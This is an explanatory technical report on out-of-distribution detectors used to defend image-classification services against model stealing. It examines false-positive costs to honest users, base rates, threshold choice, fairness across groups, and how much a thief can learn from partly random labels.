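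*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the in-distribution pictures wrongly flagged by the highest-probability detector are largely ones that the model misclassifies. The researchers compared this detector with GradNorm, which uses the model's gradients, at settings that let 95% of in-distribution pictures pass. When every ordinary test picture counted as in-distribution, the highest-probability detector did 27.54% worse than GradNorm at stopping OOD pictures. When only the pictures that the model classified correctly counted, it did 16.55% better.

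Detectors that measure distance from the training data probably behave similarly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In a two-dimensional map of the training set, many of these lay well outside the clusters of correctly classified images.

For such detectors, $a$ is therefore usually below the model's average accuracy. D-ADD may be an exception, because it can give an easy picture a random label when the rest of the account's window scores badly. Its $a$ should be closer to the average, which is about 94% for a CIFAR-10 model.

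When $a$ is low, the loss looks small, but it falls on people who already had the worst service. Suppose that a tenth of in-distribution inputs are hard and that the model gets 70% of these right, while its overall accuracy is 94%. The detector flags half of the hard inputs, regardless of whether the model would have been right, and none of the easy ones. The overall false positive rate is then 5%. Overall accuracy falls by 3 points, to 91%, but accuracy for people with hard inputs falls from 70% to 40%.

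Mei and colleagues choose the threshold by how much it reduces accuracy, which creates a related problem. With ten categories, a provider who accepts a loss of one percentage point can flag 1.2% of in-distribution inputs if the model's accuracy on those flagged inputs, $a$, is 94%, but 5% if $a$ is 30%. The provider can therefore flag more inputs without exceeding the limit when the flagged inputs are harder.

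In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied how confidence thresholds affect accuracy for different groups. Their classifiers declined to answer when confidence was low, and average accuracy on the remaining answers rose on all five datasets. Accuracy rose less, or fell, for the groups on which the model was least accurate. On a language task with pairs of sentences, a threshold that removed half of all answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

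On celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, the model was wrong more often in the worst group when it was more confident. A detector that replaced uncertain answers with random labels would therefore replace that group's more accurate answers. So $a$ can be below average for the whole population and still above average within the group where the model does worst. In another of their datasets, such a group may include patients who have not yet been diagnosed. The model looked for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, and could rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. It then did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube.

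### How rare OOD inputs change the balance

The share of random responses that goes to ordinary users depends on how common OOD inputs are, as well as on the false positive rate. The table covers a million queries to a ten-category service whose detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and 80% of OOD inputs. As before, the model would have got 70% of the wrongly flagged inputs right.

| | 1% of queries are OOD | 20% of queries are OOD |
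|---|---|---|
| In-distribution queries | 990,000 | 800,000 |
| False positives | 49,500 | 40,000 |
| Correct flags | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| False negatives | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of random responses that go to in-distribution inputs | 86% | 20% |
| Additional wrong answers on in-distribution inputs | 29,700 | 24,000 |

When 1% of queries are OOD, about six out of seven random responses go to people who sent an in-distribution input. The model would have answered 34,650 of these inputs correctly, while choosing uniformly at random answers 4,950 correctly, so the false flags add 29,700 wrong answers. When 20% of queries are OOD, the proportions are almost reversed. With this detector, false and correct flags are equally common when about 5.9% of queries are OOD.

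In general, if $\pi$ is the OOD share of all queries and $t$ is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, the share of flags that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi t}$$

In both columns, an ordinary user can expect three additional wrong answers per hundred queries. Some attacks need 20 million queries, so a theft in progress can sharply raise the OOD share, and most of the detector's flags will then be correct. But ordinary users lose the same three percentage points of accuracy when there is no attack. Some OOD queries also come from honest users with unusual inputs. If these users send half of the OOD queries in the first column and the detector flags theirs at the same rate as the rest, 93% of the random responses go to honest people.

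According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson applied this principle to computer intrusion detection in 2000, and it is still unclear in that field how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data. They used a detector that searched market prices for the moments of official economic announcements, and checked its detections against an official calendar. They tested it on three sets of candidate dates. Where every date had an announcement, none of the detections was false. Where 82% did, 9.0% of detections were false, and where about 10% did, 81.7% were. The detector's false positive rate was about 36% throughout, but it could not be measured from the first set, which had no dates without announcements.

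Tests of model-stealing defences can overstate how often a detector's flags are correct if attack queries make up an unrealistically large share of the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows the same effect in detectors for failed runs by AI agents. In the test data, 87% of runs had failed, and at least 97% of the detector's flags were correct. The paper calculates that, at a false positive rate of 10%, only 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

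A lower false positive rate can make up for the rarity of the inputs a detector is meant to catch. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks on a communication system. If the attacks become ten times rarer, the share of its interventions that are correct drops from 47.6% to 8.3%. That share returns to 47.4% if the false positive rate also falls tenfold. In the million-query example, cutting $f$ from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the share of random responses that go to in-distribution inputs from 86% to 38%.

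### What a missed OOD input costs

The detector in the first column also misses 2,000 OOD inputs. What these false negatives cost depends on why the provider installed the detector.

Random labels don't achieve one of the aims, which was to stop people from relying on unsupported guesses. If all 10,000 OOD queries in the example show things outside the model's categories, all 10,000 users get a baseless answer whether the detector catches 80% of them or none. The 29,700 additional wrong answers therefore do nothing to further this aim.

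The missed inputs are also few compared with the model's ordinary mistakes. If its accuracy on in-distribution inputs is 94%, another 44,550 wrong answers go to users whose inputs were in-distribution and passed the detector. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to test how much it would help with such errors. When the OOD inputs belonged to new categories, it still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most of their experiments, and it did worse when the inputs were altered versions of known categories. They conclude that a safety monitor should predict the model's errors directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) discusses the distinction between detecting OOD inputs and predicting errors in work on camera-guided landing.

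If the provider wants to stop theft, each false negative gives the attacker a real answer, and the number of false negatives matters more than their rate. A thief who sends 50,000 OOD queries to this detector gets 10,000 real answers and 40,000 random ones, and he can buy more. Mei and colleagues argue that perfect detection may be unnecessary because a small number of missed queries may not carry enough information to make a good copy. That is plausible if the detector misses a few dozen queries, but less so if it misses thousands.

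Counting false negatives also leaves out the kind of thief Cheng and colleagues worry about, who sends pictures that resemble the training data. His queries are not OOD, so the real answers he receives are not false negatives.

### Three settings of the threshold

A provider can reduce false negatives by making the threshold stricter, but this produces more false positives. The next table shows three settings for the same service, again with a million queries, 1% of them OOD. The values in the first three rows are made up but plausible, and the rest are calculated from them.

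| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, $f$ | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| OOD inputs caught | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Model's accuracy on wrongly flagged inputs, $a$ | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| False positives | 9,900 | 49,500 | 148,500 |
| False negatives | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share of random responses that go to in-distribution inputs | 66% | 86% | 94% |
| Additional wrong answers on in-distribution inputs | 3,960 | 29,700 | 106,920 |
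| Accuracy lost on in-distribution inputs | 0.4 points | 3.0 points | 10.8 points |

$a$ rises from left to right because a stricter threshold also flags easier inputs. As $f$ and $a$ rise, the loss grows faster than the false positive rate. From the lenient setting to the strict one, $f$ becomes 15 times higher and the loss 27 times higher.

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one catches 3,000 more OOD queries and causes 25,740 more wrong answers, or about nine for each extra query caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one causes about 51 for each. If 20% of queries were OOD, these ratios would fall to about 0.35 and 2. A strict threshold can therefore be reasonable for a service under heavy attack but very wasteful for one that attackers rarely target.

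*Structural Baselines Matter* recommends setting the detector's threshold by how many alerts the system's operators can handle. This works when someone reviews each alert, because too many false alarms soon create a backlog. A random response needs no reviewer, and the user still gets a label, so the provider sees no backlog or complaints to suggest that the threshold is too strict. Providers of such a service therefore need to measure their false positives deliberately.

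### What a clean test set leaves out

Kariyappa and Qureshi, like Mei and colleagues, limit the accuracy loss only on in-distribution inputs, so the accuracy that honest users lose on unusual inputs doesn't affect where the threshold is set.

The loss formula also applies to her if $f$ and $a$ describe inputs like hers. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps, and their model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Under the broad definition of OOD, a perfect detector might flag all of the brightened pictures. Random labels would then reduce accuracy on them to 10%, a loss of 70.4 points at the first step and 27.9 at the last. Users whose pictures are only slightly unusual would lose the most, because the model still classifies most of those pictures correctly.

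Suppose that 5% of honest queries are pictures like those at the first step, and that the detector flags 80% of them. Accuracy on these pictures falls by about 56 points, which lowers the average for all honest queries by 2.8 points. If the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary pictures, with $a$ at 70%, the loss measured on the clean test set is 0.06 points. The loss across all honest queries is almost 50 times as large. A detector that recognised unusual pictures better would increase this loss without changing its results on the clean test set.

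Users who send inputs outside the model's categories, such as the kitchen, lose no accuracy by this measure because the model had no correct answer for those inputs.

*Model Privacy* (2025) has a more suitable definition. It measures the cost of a defence on the queries $X_i$ that an honest user actually sends:

$$u_n=\mathbb{E}\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_U\big(f^*(X_i),\tilde Y_i\big)\right\}$$

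Here $f^*(X_i)$ is the model's own answer, $\tilde Y_i$ is the answer the service returns, and $\ell_U$ expresses how much the difference matters to this user. If $\ell_U$ counts changed labels, the measure is 4.5% for a service with ten categories and $f=5\%$, whatever the value of $a$. Hard and easy inputs count equally, so many flags on hard inputs will still raise the measure. It also counts changes to answers that were already wrong, so it is useful alongside accuracy but shouldn't replace it.

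A provider or researcher who wants to show what such a defence costs should report these figures, all at the threshold that the service really uses:

- **$f$ and $a$ separately, for ordinary inputs.** A loss of one point could mean a few flags on easy inputs or several times as many on hard ones.
- **The flag rate and the accuracy before and after the defence, for honest unusual users.** The test needs inputs that real customers might send, such as scans from a second hospital or photographs from another kind of camera.
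- **The same figures for each group of users, including the worst-served group.** *FairReL* (2026), which concerns deepfake detection, calculates a false positive rate for each demographic group and adds up how far the groups deviate from the overall rate.
- **False negatives for each kind of OOD input.** *In or Out?* (2023) recommends this because an average doesn't tell readers how a detector handles the kinds they care about.
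- **The share of random responses that go to honest users, over a range of plausible OOD shares.** *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises giving a range because providers rarely know the true share.

The service has to measure the figures for groups itself, because results from other systems are a poor guide. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, ran two detectors on two collections of face photographs and compared how often they flagged people with and without each of 111 attributes. In more than 70% of cases, the two rates differed by less than a fifth. But one detector flagged bearded people in one collection more than three times as often as everyone else, while the ratio was below 1.3 in the other three combinations of detector and collection. Fewer than 2% of groups did badly in every combination. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*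 (2024) reported worse results, with all the detectors prone to flag the disadvantaged group disproportionately, although its data were simulated.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose a single score for a test set that mixes in-distribution and OOD inputs. An answer counts as a success only if the input is in-distribution, the system accepts it and the model classifies it correctly. Accepting an OOD input and rejecting an in-distribution one both count as failures. The score is good for ranking detectors because it penalises both errors. It is less informative about a working service, because it uses the thresholds that give the best result on the test set, whereas a provider has to choose a threshold without knowing the right answers.

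Small test sets limit the precision of all these figures. Flowers-17 contains only 1,360 pictures. Even if a detector flagged none of them, and each picture were an independent trial, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary queries would answer about 2,000 of them at random.

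## How often do detectors make these mistakes?

The made-up detector in the million-query example flagged 5% of in-distribution inputs and caught 80% of OOD ones. At the same false positive rate, good published detectors also catch about 80% of pictures of things quite unlike the training data, but often less than half of pictures of things similar to it. They also flag many odd-looking pictures of known categories, including ones the model would have classified correctly.

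### How researchers score a detector

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve shows the shares of in-distribution and OOD inputs that pass at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A detector that guesses at random has an area of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

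The other common measure is FPR95. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, then measure the share of OOD inputs that also pass. This share is the false negative rate, or "miss rate", when the detector wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But a service has to choose one, and a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold the service needs. Suppose that the scores of both kinds of input follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between one score of each kind then has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

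$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{miss rate}=1-\Phi(d-z)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z$ depends on the false positive rate that the provider accepts: 1.645 for 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.

| AUROC | OOD inputs missed at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 99% | 5% | 17% | 42% |

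This detector has an area of 95%, but it misses a quarter of OOD inputs at 5% false positives and more than three quarters at 0.1%. The area averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all honest customers. The figures on the right-hand side of the table are the relevant ones for a service that sends random labels. If the service has ten categories and the model would have labelled 70% of the flagged inputs correctly, it can flag only about 0.17% of in-distribution inputs before accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points.

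Real scores don't follow normal distributions exactly, but published results come fairly close to the formula. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an area of 91.81% and a miss rate of 37.26% for a detector that separates CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures. The formula gives a miss rate of 37.3%. On the same task, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an area of 86.91% and a miss rate of 48.06% for another detector, OpenMax, where the formula gives 52%. The standard miss rate assumes 5% false positives, so a provider with a stricter limit has to measure it again.

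### Far and near OOD inputs

According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), the standard OpenOOD tests divide OOD pictures into near and far. Near OOD pictures show categories that the model hasn't learned but that resemble ones it has, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 model. Far OOD pictures, such as handwritten digits, house numbers or close-ups of textures, differ much more in content or style.

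The table gives miss rates at a 5% false-positive rate for two detectors from 2026. The one in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. *AOE* refines outlier exposure, the training technique used in Adaptive Misinformation.

| Detector | Known categories | Near OOD missed | Far OOD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | 37.3% (CIFAR-100) | 0.0% (digits) |
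| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-100 | 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% (digits) |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | 60.9% (NINCO, a set of new categories) | 18.2% (textures) |
| *AOE* | CIFAR-10 | 18.4% (average of several sets) | 11.9% (average) |
| *AOE* | CIFAR-100 | 30.6% (average) | 45.7% (average) |

The last row breaks the pattern because the detector missed more far pictures than near ones. Ordinary outlier exposure did the same on CIFAR-100, missing 30.7% of near pictures and 54.8% of far ones, while PSKD, another detector in the comparison, missed 54.8% and 51.6%. The extra training pictures probably resembled the near test sets, so the classifier learned to recognise those and gained nothing on the far ones. Far pictures can also be hard to detect without this effect. The detector in *RankOOD* (2025) came second among those compared on far OOD pictures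 for CIFAR-100, but still missed 47.4% of them.

Near OOD results matter for model stealing because simulated thieves attacked CIFAR-10 models by sending them CIFAR-100 pictures. The CLIP-based detector misses about as many of these pictures as the simple highest-probability detector did in Mei and colleagues' tests, and far more than D-ADD's detector. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

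A provider also can't assume that the best detector for everyday photographs will be best for other kinds of image. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 collections of medical images, covering tissue samples, keyhole surgery and brain scans, and found that results on everyday photographs did not carry over to these images.

### Does a more accurate classifier make detection easier?

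Earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers tend to support better detectors, but most of these studies compared networks of different designs or used only a few detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet by different methods. They tested each one with 21 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, using eight sets of OOD pictures. These included near and far sets, "extreme" sets such as handwritten digits, and synthetic pictures that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

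For classifiers up to 76.19% accurate, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these classifiers were adversarially trained, which makes a network harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures but often lowers its accuracy. Above 76.19%, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.08). Over the whole range, the correlation was close to zero (0.04).

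A more accurate classifier can have a higher miss rate. Krumpl and colleagues tested one classifier, trained with a method called AugMix, that had an accuracy of 77.63% and an average miss rate of 40.78%. Another, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, had an accuracy of 80.92% but a miss rate of 62.90%. TorchVision 2 includes two techniques that blend or splice different training pictures together. Krumpl and colleagues found that these techniques compress the classifier's internal features, and they think this makes in-distribution and OOD pictures overlap more.

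Because the correlation is only −0.08, a provider can't judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it works with, or conclude that accurate classifiers are generally harder to protect. AUROC isn't a safe guide either. Two of the other classifiers had almost the same accuracy (79.97% and 79.95%) and AUROC (83.42% and 83.47%), but their miss rates were 47.52% and 57.26%.

Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The kind of OOD picture accounted for 34% and the pairing of classifier and detector for 21%. The classifier alone accounted for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. Many detectors did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop them. A provider therefore needs to test the exact combination of classifier and detector it plans to use. The study covers only one network design, though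 a small follow-up with vision transformers, a newer type of network, supported its main findings.

The experiments also give some idea of whose inputs are wrongly flagged. The highest-probability detector separated correctly classified pictures from OOD ones with an AUROC of 90.72%, but its AUROC for misclassified pictures was only 67.70% because it confused many of them with OOD inputs. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from several layers of the network, scored 89.67% for correctly classified pictures and 89.66% for misclassified ones, so it probably flags easy and hard pictures about equally often. That would be fairer to people with hard inputs, but each false positive would reduce accuracy more on average.

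### New categories and changed conditions

Flagging an input from a new category doesn't reduce accuracy, but if only the conditions have changed, such as the camera or the speaker's dialect, the model's answer may well be right. Such a change alters the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ but not the relation between inputs and labels $P(y\mid x)$.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested how well detectors can tell the two situations apart. They collected 31,807 pictures from 637 new categories, using the same larger collection that the classifier's training pictures came from, so that differences in style would not give the new pictures away. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of these pictures and counted how many correctly classified pictures of known categories the detector also rejected.

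| Detector | Ordinary photographs rejected | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs rejected | Drawings, toys and other renditions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy (uses the scores before softmax) | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM (uses scores and internal features) | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN (distance to the nearest training pictures) | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

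The classifier had labeled every picture in this table correctly. With a thousand categories, giving the rejected pictures random labels would make almost all of those answers wrong. A user with corrupted photographs would therefore lose more than half of the correct answers under the detector that rejects the fewest pictures, and over 90% under the one that rejects the most, while a quarter of the pictures from new categories would still get through.

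Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) scored one ostrich photograph above 99% of the new-category pictures. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct scored it above only about 61% of the new-category pictures. They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. No picture is in-distribution for such a network, yet the detectors consistently gave blurred pictures low scores and noisy ones high scores. These detectors apparently measure, in part, how a picture looks, regardless of what the model has learned.

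These results come from an older type of network, and newer models may do better. *ClusterMine* (2025) includes tests of a detector called PosMine with a large version of CLIP. When the threshold let 95% of ordinary test photographs pass, the detector missed 24.8% of OOD pictures on average. It missed 32.9% when the threshold let 95% of sketches pass, and 35.9% when it let 95% of other artistic renditions pass. Serving these users properly would therefore mean missing moderately more OOD pictures, and the provider would have to set the threshold with their pictures in mind. At the threshold for ordinary photographs, the detector would flag more than 5% of the sketches.

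Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag inputs from changed conditions. Li and colleagues often prefer a model that can handle such inputs, and "full-spectrum" tests, like those used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), count them as in-distribution. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that in medicine, where training data are scarce, detecting a change of scanner may be more realistic than making the model work despite it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that some changes leave the model without a sound basis for an answer even though the categories are the same. In *OpenMIBOOD*, for example, a model looks for Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. CT scans of the same patients have the same correct diagnoses but show brain shrinkage less clearly.

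*TrustLoRA* (2025) avoids the dispute by using the same standard as Guérin and colleagues, which is whether the model's answer would be right. This is probably the best standard for protecting honest users, since it doesn't matter to them why their input looked strange. The medical argument for flagging also assumes that a person learns of the flag and can look at the scan, which a hidden random label prevents.

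### Why one threshold treats groups differently

A single threshold produces different false positive rates for groups whose scores differ. Suppose that 90% of a service's honest users have normally distributed scores, and the other 10%, who use older cameras, score one standard deviation lower on average. If the provider sets the threshold so that 5% of all honest inputs fail, the false positive rate is 3.3% for the majority and 20% for those with older cameras. One tenth of the users then receive about 40% of the false positives, even though the overall rate of 5% looks acceptable.

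Setting a separate threshold for each group can even out false alarm rates, if the provider chooses the right groups. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) studies systems that draw boxes around objects in a picture. With a single threshold, false alarm rates varied greatly with the size of the box and whether it touched the picture's edge. For one system tested on driving scenes, the largest discrepancy in any group was 49.1 percentage points. Setting thresholds by size alone didn't reduce it (50.7 points), but setting them by both size and edge contact cut it to 5.5.

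Some of the inequality is unavoidable for any detector that judges one item at a time. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proves this for another kind of detector, which tries to tell AI-written essays from students' own work. The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. "The detector flags this essay" is one such event, so the share of AI essays that the detector flags, $\beta$, can exceed the share that it flags in a student group $G$ by at most the distance between them:

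$$f_G\ \ge\ \beta-\mathrm{TV}(p_G,\,p_{\text{AI}})$$

In Garland's example, 10% of students write so much like AI that the distance is 0.05 or less. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must falsely flag at least 75% of these students' essays. Even if it never flags anyone else, that makes at least 750 false accusations among 10,000 students who wrote their own work. If the university instead limits the false positive rate to 1% for every student, and the closest student is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

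Garland chose these numbers to illustrate the bound, and nobody has measured such distances for individual students. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to a thief's queries. If scans from a second hospital are at a distance of 0.3 from the thief's pictures, a detector that judges each picture separately and catches 80% of the thief's must flag at least half of the hospital's scans. A better score can't lower this minimum, but more evidence can. Garland suggests that universities look at drafts or at several pieces of a student's work, much as D-ADD uses several queries from one account.

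### Thresholds after deployment

A provider sets the threshold on data from before the launch, but customers later buy new cameras and photograph new things. If honest users' scores are normally distributed and fall by half a standard deviation on average, a threshold that used to flag 5% of their inputs will flag 12.6%. Retraining the classifier can also shift the scores, and a different detector may then work better, because a detector's performance depends heavily on the classifier it is paired with.

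Recalibration is simple in principle:

1. The provider collects recent inputs and has someone check that they belong to the known categories. The sample should include unusual conditions that the model handles well.
2. It runs them through the current classifier and detector, and sorts them by score.
3. It places the new threshold just above the share of inputs that it is willing to flag. For 5% of 1,000 inputs, that means just above the 50th lowest score.
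4. It checks the false positive rate for each group of users, and the miss rate on several kinds of OOD input, before it puts the threshold into use.

A provider needs a large sample to set a threshold accurately for a low false positive rate. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually be within about a percentage point of the target. If the target is 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 inputs falls below the threshold, and the provider would need about 100,000 inputs to know the rate to within roughly a tenth of its value.

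Always flagging the lowest-scoring 5% of all traffic, without the checking, would take less work, but it can catch at most a quarter of a thief's queries if he sends 20% of the traffic. When nobody is attacking, this rule still flags 5% of all queries, nearly all of them from honest customers.

A provider can also test whether its inputs have changed in ways that could harm the classifier's accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test that needs no labels for the new data. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the original data and to disagree with it as much as possible on a recent sample. If they disagree much more on the recent sample than on fresh data of the original kind, the original training data is no longer enough to determine the right answers. A thief's queries could produce the same result as a change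 in customers' photographs, so the provider has to find out the cause before moving the threshold. Loosening it would help a thief, while leaving it in place would send more random labels to honest customers.

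## How much can someone still learn from partly random answers?

When a detector misses some of the queries a thief sends to copy a model, the thief receives a mixture of real and random labels and can't tell them apart. He can still learn from the mixture because the real labels follow a consistent pattern and the random ones don't. The quality of his copy depends on how many real labels he gets and which inputs they belong to.

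### Why the real label stays in front

Suppose that every query, whatever it shows, has a probability $t$ of getting a label drawn evenly from $K$ categories. Otherwise it gets the model's own prediction, the real label. Since the draw itself hits the real label one time in $K$,

$$P(\text{real label})=(1-t)+\frac{t}{K},\qquad P(\text{each other label})=\frac{t}{K}$$

With ten categories and $t = 0.8$, the real label comes back 28% of the time and each of the others 8%. The difference is always $1-t$, so the real label stays the most frequent for any $t$ below 1. A network trained on enough of these answers learns to give a tulip picture 28% for "tulip" and 8% for each other category, so its top category is right even though its confidence is too low.

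The same holds on average if the service returns probabilities. If the model gives category $k$ the probability $p_k$, the average answer is

$$q_k=(1-t)\,p_k+\frac{t}{K}$$

which squeezes the probabilities together without changing their order. A proof by Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, rests on this fact. They showed that suitable networks trained on such labels approach the best achievable accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that the share of wrong labels stays below $(K-1)/K$. A random draw is sometimes right, so the share of wrong labels is $t(K-1)/K$, and their condition comes down to $t<1$. In their simulations with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell very slowly until the share of wrong labels came close to that limit, which is 90% for ten categories.

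In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits to the training set for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 by pure chance, yet the best network still recognised 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. Their explanation is that a network adjusts its weights after a whole batch of examples, so the adjustments due to random labels roughly cancel out while those due to correct labels add up. Larger networks did better, and the simplest one they tried reached only 40% on the digits.

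*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested random labels as a defence for models that classify the items in a network, such as products that people buy together. The service returned only category names and changed 10% of them, and the attacker could ask about 100 items. The defence lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model from 91.2% to 90.0% on the Physics dataset, from 82.5% to 79.1% on Reddit, and by between 0.5 and 4.3 points on the other three datasets.

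The undefended Physics model was 96.0% accurate. If the service changed 10% of its answers to every customer, accuracy for honest customers would drop by almost ten points, to about 86%. The thief's copy would lose about one point, so it would be more accurate than the service.

### How many answers it takes

Priebe and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data, but a thief has a limited number of queries. After $n$ answers about inputs that the model treats alike, the real label leads each of the others by about $n(1-t)$ on average. The chance fluctuations in that lead grow only with $\sqrt n$. The number of answers he needs therefore rises roughly with

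$$\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}$$

so halving the share of real answers quadruples the number of queries.

The digit experiments fit this rule well. With ten random labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 examples in total. With 50 random labels for each correct one, they needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 examples in total. That is 23 times as many examples, and the rule predicts about 21.

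A thief with 50,000 queries would collect fewer than a thousand real labels at the second of these rates, which is far too few. But 510,000 queries would cost only $255 at Google's 2016 minimum price, and some data-free attacks use 20 million queries. The thief's limited budget therefore protects the model only slightly unless nearly all the answers are random.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) counts the queries needed to extract a simpler target, a linear model with 64 input features and two categories. Extracting it almost exactly took 900 queries when every answer was real and 36,546 when the service flipped 40% of its answers. Flipping 40% corresponds to $t = 0.8$, because with two categories a random label is right half the time. The number of queries rose about 41-fold, compared with 25-fold under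 the rule, but the two query counts aren't strictly comparable because the attack on the noisy service used a different algorithm. At Amazon's prices, the cost of the theft rose from $0.09 to $3.65, while an honest customer of the noisy service would have got a wrong answer 40% of the time.

### When the detector chooses the inputs

This assumes that every query has the same chance of a random label. A real detector randomizes labels based on the input or the account's recent inputs, which can leave the thief much worse off or somewhat better off.

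Suppose he sends 50,000 pictures to the flower service and the detector flags 80% of them. A detector that judges each picture on its own always flags the same ones. Perhaps 40,000 of his pictures show kitchens, which always get random labels, and 10,000 look enough like flowers to get real labels every time. For the kitchens $t$ is 1, and no number of queries reveals which labels the model would have given them. If the flags fell at random instead, each kind of picture would still get its real label more often than any other.

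However, the 10,000 real labels belong to the pictures that most resemble flowers, and those are probably the most useful for copying a flower model. The randomly labelled kitchens also do less damage to his training set than one might expect, because a network can apparently learn them and still recognize flowers. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network, adding randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures lowered its accuracy only about half as much as adding randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and images of pure noise hardly lowered it at all.

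This explains most of the gap between the defences in the earlier tests, where copies scored 77.2% under Adaptive Misinformation and 12.42% under D-ADD. With 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures passing, the highest-probability detector let through 34.46% of the thief's pictures, and D-ADD's detector let through 0.03%. Out of 50,000 queries, that is about 17,000 real answers in the first case and about 15 in the second. The defences themselves ran at other thresholds, so their numbers of real answers were different, but the contrast is so large that this hardly matters.

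Spreading the 15 real answers at random would not help the thief either. If the rule from the digit experiments still held when only 0.03% of answers were real, he would need about two billion queries to reach 90% accuracy on digits. That is a long extrapolation from two data points, but it shows why catching 99.97% of queries has such a different effect from catching 99%. At 99%, Rolnick and colleagues' network still recognised nine digits in ten.

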